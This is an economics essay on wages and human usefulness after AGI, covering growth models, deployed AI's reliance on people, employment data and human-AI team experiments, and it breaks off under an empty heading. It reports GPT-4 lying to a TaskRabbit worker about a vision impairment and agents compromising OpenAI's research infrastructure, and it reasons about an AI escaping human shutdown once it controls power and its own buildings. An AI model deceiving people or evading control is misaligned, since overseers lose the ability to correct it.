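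In their *Discussion* of the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make this objection in general terms. They think it is unclear whether workers would gain from a move from today's partial automation to full automation, and they cite research by David Autor and Neil Thompson finding that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. I would give this objection a lot of weight if the question were whether today's workers should look forward to AGI, because they would be starting from today's economy.

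The proof also assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. A real zone would need farmland, energy and materials, and would have to take them from an economy where machines could use them too. Suppose output depends on work and land, with 70% of income going to work and 30% to land. Suppose also that land is fixed, and that AI workers as productive as humans arrive until there are 999 for every person.

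| Income going to | Before AI | With 999 AI workers per person |
|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 70 | 9 |
| Landowners | 30 | 3,780 |
| Owners of the AI | 0 | 8,800 |

The economy is about 126 times larger, and human wages have fallen by 87%. The workers can't move to a zone of their own, because renting the land they used before would cost 3,780 and they could produce only 100 on it.

Restrepo acknowledges this, but replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, the total of wages and returns to land would still rise. This holds in the table, where the total rises from 100 to about 3,790, but a worker who owns no land would not benefit from that increase.

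The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss the proof on their podcast. Fradkin calls the idea that people could simply go off and recreate their own economy "a ridiculous argument". In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, they point out that a powerful AI might use up the resources before people got to them. Benzell adds that investors might stop paying for the tools and training that make people productive, because investing in AI would earn more. The model can't capture this because its only capital is compute. Even so, Benzell sees about a 70% chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI, and Fradkin about 80%. Both doubt that AI will take over every job.

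### Wages too low to live on

A fixed supply of land can push wages below the cost of staying alive. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, gives two versions of this argument, one for the years just after AGI and one for the distant future.

In the near term, the scarce input would be physical capital such as factories and railways. Doubling the American rail network would take a very long time, while the world's stock of compute doubles every few years. If AI workers multiply faster than the equipment they need, each extra worker adds less, and wages fall for humans and AIs alike. Barnett doesn't put much weight on this argument, because AI would also speed up construction and research. He thinks wages could well rise for many years.

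He argues that, in the long run, technology must stop improving. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, land and energy remain scarce while the number of AIs keeps growing. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and the survivors' labour became scarcer. AIs remove that floor if they can run on less energy than equally productive people need, because their numbers can then keep growing after human wages have dropped below the price of food.

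In an essay for Epoch AI, Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. The long-run argument seems sound, but it gives little indication of when wages would fall. In the land example, an eightfold rise in productivity would have restored the old wage, even with 999 AIs per person. Wages over the next few decades therefore depend on whether productivity grows faster than land and energy become scarce, and Barnett has no strong evidence about that.

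### The last human task

Repairers in the first example did best just before machines learned to do repairs. The economist Charles Jones calls essential tasks "weak links" when they lag behind the rest and so hold back the whole economy. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, even huge progress on most of them adds little to output.

Amdahl's law describes a special case of this. Suppose 1% of tasks need people, machines become a thousand times more productive at the other 99%, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (how easily one can replace another) is one half. Output then rises 91-fold, which is also the speed-up Amdahl's law gives for a job that is 1% human. The people doing the last 1% of tasks would receive 91% of all income, assuming that workers whose jobs disappeared can't move into those tasks and push down pay.

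In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by complexity, measured by the compute a machine needs, and assume that machines master more complex tasks over time. Wages depend on how fast automation advances compared with how fast machines accumulate. If automation gets too far ahead, there are too few machines for all the tasks they could do, so people still do some of those tasks. Because workers can switch jobs, everyone's wage then falls to what a machine earns, even while some tasks still require people.

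They simulate four cases:

- Human tasks have no upper limit of complexity, and machines master a constant fraction of the remainder each year. Wages rise forever. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) gives growth of about 2% a year for this case.
- Complexity has a limit, and machines reach it within 20 years. Output grows much faster, but wages collapse as full automation approaches.
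- Machines reach the limit within five years. Growth is about ten times the normal rate, and wages collapse sooner.
- AI quickly automates a large block of work, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse and then recover once the stock of machines has caught up.

Superintelligence, as defined here, rules out the first and last cases unless society forbids machines to do some of the work. In the other two, wages collapse when all work is automated, no matter how much people save.

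This collapse is compatible with Restrepo's proof. In both models people lose the premium they earned when only they could do their work, and his proof only sets a minimum for what they still earn. He also shows that how fast wages fall depends on what limits automation. If AI can already do a job but compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful, firms automate a job as soon as somebody works out how, and pay drops abruptly when the last task a group of workers can do is automated.

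*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) presents a more optimistic model, in which better AI replaces people at some tasks but raises wages overall. Wages would fall only if AI could substitute for labour much more easily than standard estimates suggest. This is reassuring about AI as a tool but less so about superintelligence, because those estimates describe economies in which machines could do only part of the work.

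### Things that people want a human to make

If people want certain work done by a human, some *α* could stay infinite, which would violate Restrepo's first assumption. He doubts that this matters much. He argues that a parent with a sick child would not refuse a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch, and that enough compute can make up for any such shortcoming. This is persuasive for medicine, where the patient mainly wants to get well. Thompson and colleagues answer with the example of sport, where spectators pay to see humans struggle, so no amount of compute can replace a human sprinter.

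They also show that an economy can grow indefinitely without automating everything, as long as the tasks it does automate are enough to sustain growth by themselves. A worker can therefore be impossible to replace even if growth doesn't depend on them. Athletes, for example, might keep their jobs, but they could not hold back the rest of the economy by going on strike.

What such workers earn depends on how spending changes as people get richer. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* uses the example of concerts, where human performers are part of what the customer is buying, and concludes that robots outnumbering us doesn't by itself show that labour's share of income will vanish. If people always spend a tenth of their income on human performers, labour's share can't fall below a tenth. If they buy the same number of concerts at the same price while their income grows a hundredfold,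 the share of income they spend on concerts falls by 99%.

Benzell gives an example of a job that AI could not take over by doing it better. In the Jewish ceremony of *pidyon haben*, parents redeem a firstborn son by paying five silver coins to a member of the priestly family. But the price is a fixed weight of silver, so unless silver became much more valuable, the ceremony would make up an ever smaller share of a growing economy.

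Restrepo and his discussants argue about human-made goods from examples, without data on what buyers pay for them. The closest measured evidence is research cited by Thompson and colleagues, which finds that people spend a larger share of their income on healthcare, education and entertainment as they get richer. This is encouraging because all three now employ many people. But buyers have never had a good alternative to human nurses and teachers, so the data can't separate demand for these services from demand for humans to provide them. Even a proven premium for handmade mugs wouldn't guarantee potters good wages, because they would face competition from everyone who had lost another job.

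Governments could also reserve work for people by law. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests and judges. If there are enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing even when full automation is possible. They also find that slowing automation could raise wages considerably, but the economy would lose a growing fraction of its output.

### How fast compute can grow

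If compute stopped growing, labour's share would stop falling. If compute levelled off at 10²⁴ flops, a thousand times Restrepo's figure for today, people would still account for 89% of the total, even on the low estimate of the brain's computing power. Their share would be smaller on the much lower estimates of the compute needed for office work.

Thompson and colleagues think growth in compute could slow considerably. The performance of ordinary processors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Graphics chips kept improving for longer, though they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms have made up for some of the slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, but algorithms also have theoretical limits.

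Rising spending has driven much of the recent growth. Yango cites an estimate by Korinek and McKelvey that American spending on AI compute grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, it would grow 80-fold in five years. Spending can't keep growing that fast unless AI makes the economy grow very fast too.

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* argues that labour's share of income approaches zero only if investors still have reason to add machines however many already exist, which requires machines to keep earning more than their depreciation plus the return savers demand for waiting. Rapid progress makes this harder because it makes last year's AI obsolete. Land shortages would also make it harder, but they would push wages down too, so workers could end up with a larger share of income and still be poor.

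Finally, automation may be possible long before it is worth the cost. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of computer vision which estimated that human labour would remain cheaper at many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. At that rate, costs would fall a thousandfold in ten years, compared with less than three at the 13-fold annual fall that Epoch AI measured. Epoch AI's figure covers only answers to test questions, and installing a working system in a factory involves much more, so the true rate for most jobs probably lies in between.

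### Who owns the machines

Falling wages do no harm in Korinek and Suh's basic model, because a single representative household owns all the labour and capital. It gains more as the owner of the machines than it loses in wages. Restrepo's argument that AGI can't make us collectively worse off, even without the income from compute, also depends on ownership. He assumes that everyone receives what their labour or property adds to output, and reasons that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". He accepts that most income would go to the owners of compute, and suggests a universal income or treating compute as a public resource.

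In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse but are confident that most people will become far richer through investments, property and state benefits. They compare humanity's future to Qatar, where citizens make up about 6% of the workforce and live very well on an economy that migrants run. All three have an interest in this conclusion, since their company, Mechanize, aims to automate all work as soon as possible. They concede that people who own almost nothing when their jobs disappear might starve, though they think this unlikely in rich democracies.

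Qatari citizens can live this way because they control the state that decides who gets the income. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI might become powerful enough to change how income is distributed, and workers might then not even receive what their work adds to output. The no-AI zone also depends on secure ownership. None of these models includes an AI that owns itself. In the first example, with 10,000 units of compute, such an AI would keep 2,500 of the 2,510 units of output, and the ten people would share the other 10 as long as it kept paying them.

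## Observation of deployed systems: what AI still needs people for

In the growth models, people do best while some essential task still needs them, so it matters which tasks those are. In 2026, AI systems still needed people to choose and rescue research projects, check and release code, supply examples of expert work, and do nearly everything physical. Because these systems are all below superintelligence, observing them can show how quickly AI is taking over each kind of work, but not that any of it would still need a person once AI is superintelligent.

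### Choosing and rescuing research

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. The index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works without humans. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, AI "collaborates" at level 3, doing large pieces of work under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

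In August 2026 Claude led 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. In roughly another two-thirds, Claude did large pieces while a person directed it closely, which put more than 90% of the work at level 3 or above. None was at level 5. Anthropic rates its own work with the help of its own models, and the index doesn't measure how much each task matters to the result. A person who did the task that decided whether a new model was any good would still be essential, even if Claude led 99% of the tasks.

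Some of the supervision is automated too. About 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time. Software checks every action before it happens and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. Only about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a human through this system.

In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic later gave METR much better access, including interviews and test scores for unreleased models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR concluded in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That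 increase is much smaller than the eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic had reported.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

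OpenAI reports a similar division of work in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company claims to have built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

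This doesn't mean that half of those tasks would have failed without help, because a researcher might step in only to save time. Another AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was unclear. Still, longer tasks needed more steering. This fits Anthropic's finding, published in January 2026, that Claude succeeds less often at tasks that take a person longer.

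People at OpenAI also set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. High-level planning makes up very little of the text its agents produce, but this is weak evidence by itself, because someone can change a project's direction in one sentence. Help between colleagues is disappearing faster. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with technical problems saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them.

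### Two rejected papers

The best independent evidence about research direction comes from a pair of experiments by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The researchers gave an agent the central question of a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agent could not look up the answer. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and access to graphics chips and the open web. The original authors, who had already spent months on the problem, then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

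Claude Opus 4.8 did all of the engineering on two research questions, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed. It reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven researchers whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected it to get stuck on technical errors. The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

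The agents began with sensible hypotheses, much like those of the original authors, but gave them up after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers told the agents about many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents needed to start again, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. They also left more than half of their credit unspent, so a lack of money doesn't explain the result.

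Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and might have favoured their own approach. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results, but both companies have since released stronger models. The result also seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a Claude model often proposed a better next step than the human researcher, but the tasks were different. Improving one step of a project that a person has already framed is easier than noticing, alone and over several days, that the whole project is not working.

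Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving a known score, agents could speed it up a great deal without acquiring the judgement they lacked here.

### Checking and releasing code

Software development is an example of machines speeding up one stage of production while people remain at the next. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier and compared their output. The table gives the estimated combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work unattended.

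| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for approval) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits, a measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what the AI produces and the human effort that follows, so more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other.

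A simplified version of their model shows how strict this limit is. Suppose output depends equally on code, *C*, and human checking, *H*, both of which start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25,

output = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code while human checking stays the same raises output by 21%, and an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26%. This follows the same logic as Amdahl's law, except that one input can replace a little of the other.

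People may also be a bottleneck as customers. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces and found that most had more new apps since mid-2025, but they found no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may have had no time for them. The study doesn't establish which, and it leaves out most software that companies write for their own use.

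The elasticity of 0.25 applies when people still do the checking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes what one company did when its people couldn't keep up. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

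The number of pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Only part of that rise was due to AI. The main estimate by He et al. is that AI increased each developer's output by 46%. Two other statistical methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, the second of which was not statistically significant, but the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The changes were larger than before and included more new features, so developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting up their work.

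Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company didn't hold back the code until people could read it.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

About half of all pull requests got a human approval without comment, both before and after. Some of these approvals may be as much a formality as the radiologist's signature. So the reviewers were a bottleneck that the company could bypass. Their scarcity did not put them in a strong position, because a machine could do something close enough to their job.

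There was no sudden drop in quality, as neither the share of changes that developers later reversed nor the rate of follow-up fixes rose. But these measures would miss security holes or a gradual decline in people's understanding of how the software works, so it is hard to say whether the company lost anything. AI also helped much less with older code. It raised output by about 12% in code repositories created before 2022 (too little to distinguish from zero) and 44% in newer ones. This may be because old code depends on knowledge that only long-serving staff have, but the older repositories also used older technology, which could also explain the difference.

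Other research suggests that AI-written code needs more checking than human-written code but often gets no explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that in open-source projects, most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI close without any explicit review.

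### Teaching the models

AI companies also pay people to produce training material. Marketplaces such as Mercor and Surge AI recruit doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts for this. Typically an expert writes a realistic task and a list of what a good answer must contain. The model attempts the task many times, a grader scores each attempt against the list, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Mercor said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so companies still pay well for at least some expert judgement.

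Once experts have taught a model a task, developers no longer need them for that task, so experts stay in demand only as long as there are harder tasks that they can do and the model can't. By definition, a superintelligence would leave almost no such tasks. Developers already do without experts where a computer can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof or a program that must pass a test. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might make this possible for research too. If such reviewers could reliably tell good papers from bad, a company could train its models on their verdicts. The experiment couldn't test whether they can, because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

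People may remain the best source of information about what they want. Even a superintelligence couldn't know whether someone liked a meal without asking or observing them. But people give this information away all day, and it is useful only to something that is trying to please them.

### Building and repairing the machines

Almost every part of AI's physical infrastructure relies on people. Miners and refiners produce the raw materials. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and its engineers help install and maintain them in the factories of companies such as TSMC in Taiwan. Builders and electricians put up the data centres, and technicians keep the power stations running and replace failed parts. AI can help design a chip or schedule a repair, but it mostly needs people to do the physical work.

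Robots do some of this already. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, most of which repeat a narrow set of movements in a place arranged for them. General-purpose robots are much less proven. Figure, an American company, reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory over 11 months, but this was a single task in a controlled setting. When the company 1X began taking orders for a home robot in October 2025, it planned to have a human operator guide the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned. Both examples are about a year old and come from companies selling robots, so they are a poor guide to the next few years.

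AI agents can hire people for errands such as collecting a parcel or attending a meeting through RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in 2023, describes a test in which the model got a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

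Errands like these make people somewhat useful economically but give them very little leverage. The worker may not know who the customer is or what the job is for, and if one person refuses, the agent can ask another. An AI might therefore need human bodies for some purpose without depending on any particular person.

### How long the dependence could last

Today's AI would stop running if everyone stopped working. Any AI with the goal of staying in operation therefore has a reason to keep people alive, whether or not it values them. This dependence is the main source of people's strategic usefulness to AI at present. It doesn't rely on human intelligence, since a superintelligence without robots would still need someone to do physical work such as changing a fuse.

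People can also refuse permission. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. In August it restricted work on its Astra model, and the computing power used for training experiments with models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the restriction stopped one use of the machines but changed their total use little. Such orders work only while people control the machines. An AI that could run its own power supply and defend its own buildings could ignore them.

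AI needs people more urgently for some things than for others. A gas power station needs fuel all the time, while a solar farm might run for months with little attention. Chips last for years. If a tenth of them failed every year and nobody replaced any, half would still be working after about six and a half years. An AI that had secured its electricity would have roughly that long to learn to make more chips, or to get robots to do it.

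AI's dependence on people would end completely once machines could do every step from the mine to the data centre, including making and repairing the robots. As long as a single step needed people, and the AI could neither skip it nor stockpile what it produced, the AI would still depend on them. But it wouldn't have to reproduce today's industry, because it might get by with older, simpler chips or store enough spare parts to last until its own factories were ready. Nobody would have to plan the end of this dependence, because companies have commercial reasons to automate each step.

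Well before that point, the AI would need far fewer than eight billion people, because much of the world contributes very little to the supply chain for AI. It would still need more people than chip companies employ, since the workers who keep it running need farmers, doctors and teachers. Game theory can address whether the people it did need could use that dependence to bargain for good treatment.

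### Employment so far

If AI were already making many people useless to employers, employment figures might show it. The strongest sign of this is among young workers. In a 2025 paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the most exposed jobs, such as software development and customer service, while employment of older workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown. In their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", employment of the younger group in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

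One explanation is that AI can do the routine work that companies used to give to beginners, but not yet the work that takes experience. But interest rates rose and technology companies cut back after a hiring boom at about the same time as chatbots appeared, which could also have reduced junior hiring. The Stanford economists adjusted for events that affected a whole company, but this wouldn't remove a shock that fell mainly on its junior staff. In a study by He and colleagues, AI raised output by 42% for senior engineers and 27% for the lowest grade, but the differences between engineering grades were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't clearly show that AI helps senior engineers more.

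Broader studies have found smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records, and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in the first two years. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations had not changed unusually fast since the release of ChatGPT. Both studies mostly cover tools much weaker than the agents of 2026. A small group, such as new graduates, could also do badly without changing a national average much.

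Even good employment figures would be weak evidence about superintelligence, because in the growth models wages can hold up until automation is nearly complete. Both the optimistic and pessimistic forecasts are therefore compatible with most people still having jobs in 2026.

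## Controlled experiments: human-AI teams against AI working alone

Unlike employment and output figures, experiments can show whether a person adds anything to a machine that already does the job better, if researchers compare people alone, AI alone, and the two together on the same task. The results bear directly on Yampolskiy's claim that a human joined to a much better machine would only hold it back, although no AI tested so far is superintelligent.

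Many reports of successful teamwork leave out the AI working alone. Suppose an AI gets 90% of cases right, a doctor gets 70%, and the doctor using the AI gets 85%. The doctor has improved by 15 points, but a hospital that cared only about accuracy would do better to let the AI decide. The case for hybrids needs complementarity, in which the team does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write this as

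*L*(team) < min{*L*(human), *L*(AI)},

where *L* is the error that each makes over the same set of cases.

They also point out that an incompetent person and a poor AI can meet this definition by doing slightly less badly together than either would alone. A tiny gain counts as much as a large one, regardless of the time and effort it took. And nobody can check whether a team has achieved complementarity until the right answers are known, which is usually too late to change the decision.

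### The meta-analysis

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched 5,126 papers for experiments that reported results for humans alone, AI alone, and the two together. They found 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons.

The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a small correction for experiments with few participants. If people working alone average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of 0.64 means teams average 76.4. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would beat about 74% of people working alone.

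| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … where the human was the better partner | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … where the AI was the better partner | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| … when choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … when creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

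AI clearly helped people, but on average the teams did worse than the better partner working alone. The fourth row matters most because a superintelligence would be the better partner at essentially every task. The result for creative tasks is more hopeful, but it rests on 34 comparisons, and the true effect could easily be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes inspiration, where people did better, with routine filling-in, where AI did as well or better. With a superintelligence, people would lose their advantage in inspiration.

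The results behind these averages vary widely. Vaccaro and colleagues report an *I*² of 97.7%, which means that nearly all the spread came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to how any particular team will do.

The experiments are also old by the standards of AI. The latest appeared about three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and most tested much simpler systems that sorted images or text into categories. Over 95% of the systems worked the same way, with the AI making a suggestion and a person making the final decision. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the job to the person and the AI in advance. Their average was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to +0.87, which is too wide to support any conclusion. In MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), Vaccaro recommends leaving some tasks entirely to people and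 others entirely to AI. That would be sensible for today's systems, but it gives no reason to involve people once AI is better at every part.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the meta-analysis makes teams look worse than they could be. Their reanalysis, which first appeared in December 2025, covered all 74 papers that reported the experiments. In a typical experiment, each participant did about 30 tasks in one sitting, without practice and without being told which answers were right. Those conditions make it hard to learn when to trust an AI.

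Only ten of the 74 papers included feedback of this kind. Teams with feedback scored +0.12 against the better partner, while teams without it scored −0.17. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with scores of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. This could be why Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no difference on average. People may simply be persuaded by a plausible explanation unless they also learn how often such explanations are wrong.

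This evidence is only suggestive. The +0.30 figure comes from 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues say the question needs experiments designed to answer it.

Learning whom to trust may not be enough for a human-AI team to outperform the AI alone. In three studies with records of each decision, Berger and colleagues found that people gradually learned to side with the more accurate AI, as long as the task gave them useful clues. But someone who always follows a better AI can only match its performance. To learn from feedback, people also need to find out the right answer fairly soon, which is possible with a weather forecast but not with a plan that takes fifty years to play out.

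### How a weaker partner can help

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study that used the same screen layout, participant pool and AI accuracy across several tasks. On pictures of birds, the AI scored 73%, people scored 81% and teams scored 90%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people scored 55% and teams scored only 69%.

The gain on the bird pictures comes from choosing well between the AI's answer and the person's. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on only about 5% of pictures (27% × 19%), so a team that always picked the right answer when either partner had it would score 95%. The actual teams came fairly close. For the hotel reviews, the same calculation gives 88%, but the teams scored 19 points below that and 4 points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves.

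The 88% figure overstates what the people contributed, though. A review is either fake or real, so a coin toss would be right on half of the AI's mistakes, and someone who always picked the right answer when the AI and the coin disagreed would score 86.5%. The coin would still be useless in practice, because nobody could tell which tosses to believe. A weaker partner helps only if it is right about some of the things the AI gets wrong and someone can recognise when.

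Suppose an AI is right on 95 of 100 cases, and a person is right on 2 of the 5 it misses. If the person overrides the AI only in those two cases, the team gets 97 right. But each time the person replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, the team loses one. Two such mistakes among the AI's 95 correct answers erase the gain, and a third makes the team worse than the AI alone.

That is difficult for somebody who is much less accurate than the AI. If a person would get 80 cases right alone, including two that the AI gets wrong, they would be right on 78 of the AI's 95 correct cases and would wrongly disagree with it on the other 17. Unless the person has some way to tell the two useful disagreements from the 17 mistaken ones, it is better to always accept the AI's answer.

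More generally, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its mistakes that the person corrects, and *w* the share of its correct answers that the person spoils. The team beats the AI only if

*w* < *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*.

The table keeps *c* at 40%, as in the example.

| AI accuracy | AI mistakes in 10,000 cases | Mistakes the person corrects | Wrong overrides that erase the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
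| 70% | 3,000 | 1,200 | 1 in 6 correct answers |
| 95% | 500 | 200 | 1 in 48 |
| 99% | 100 | 40 | 1 in 248 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 4 | 1 in 2,498 |

If an AI is right 99.9% of the time, a human's ordinary lapses of attention could make the team less accurate than the AI alone. The table also assumes that people keep catching 40% of the mistakes as AI improves, which is probably too optimistic, since the mistakes that are easiest to catch are likely to disappear first.

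A person is most likely to help an AI by contributing information it lacks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the patients who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. If only one of them examines a patient, a positive result means a 6.5% chance of disease, because healthy people vastly outnumber sick ones. If both examine the patient and both results are positive, the chance rises to 83%, provided they rely on separate evidence. For example, the doctor might notice how the patient walks, while the AI compares the blood results with millions of others. If both looked at the same X-ray, the second opinion would add much less.

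People and language models often rely on much the same evidence. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared the errors that people and OpenAI's GPT-5 models made in two sets of forecasts. A correlation of 1 means that their errors rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.963 for questions about future events, so the two were almost always wrong in the same direction, but only 0.216 for the results of social science experiments.

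Byun and Wilder also asked when people can safely use an AI whose reliability they don't know. They proved that people can always gain something if the AI's answers have at least some known minimum connection to the truth and its errors don't tend to go the same way as theirs. If the errors do tend to go the same way, people can be sure of gaining only if

*γ* < *δ* × (the share of the variation in the human's estimates that is noise),

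where *γ* is the largest overlap in errors that they think possible and *δ* is the weakest connection between the AI and the truth that they think possible. So the more errors they share, the better the AI must be, or the worse the human. Byun and Wilder compare the team only with the human alone, so a team can meet this condition without achieving complementarity.

The researchers then tried to make the AI a better partner by changing its instructions. Telling it to argue against the obvious view worked best. On the social science forecasts, the correlation fell from 0.216 to −0.338. The AI became less accurate, with its average squared error rising from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the error of the combined forecast fell from 0.0051 to 0.0049. Here the AI was the less accurate partner, but the same principle applies when people are, so people could in theory help a superintelligence that was better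 than they were. But the gain was tiny, and no other combination of instructions and forecasts turned the correlation negative.

### Experiments with newer models

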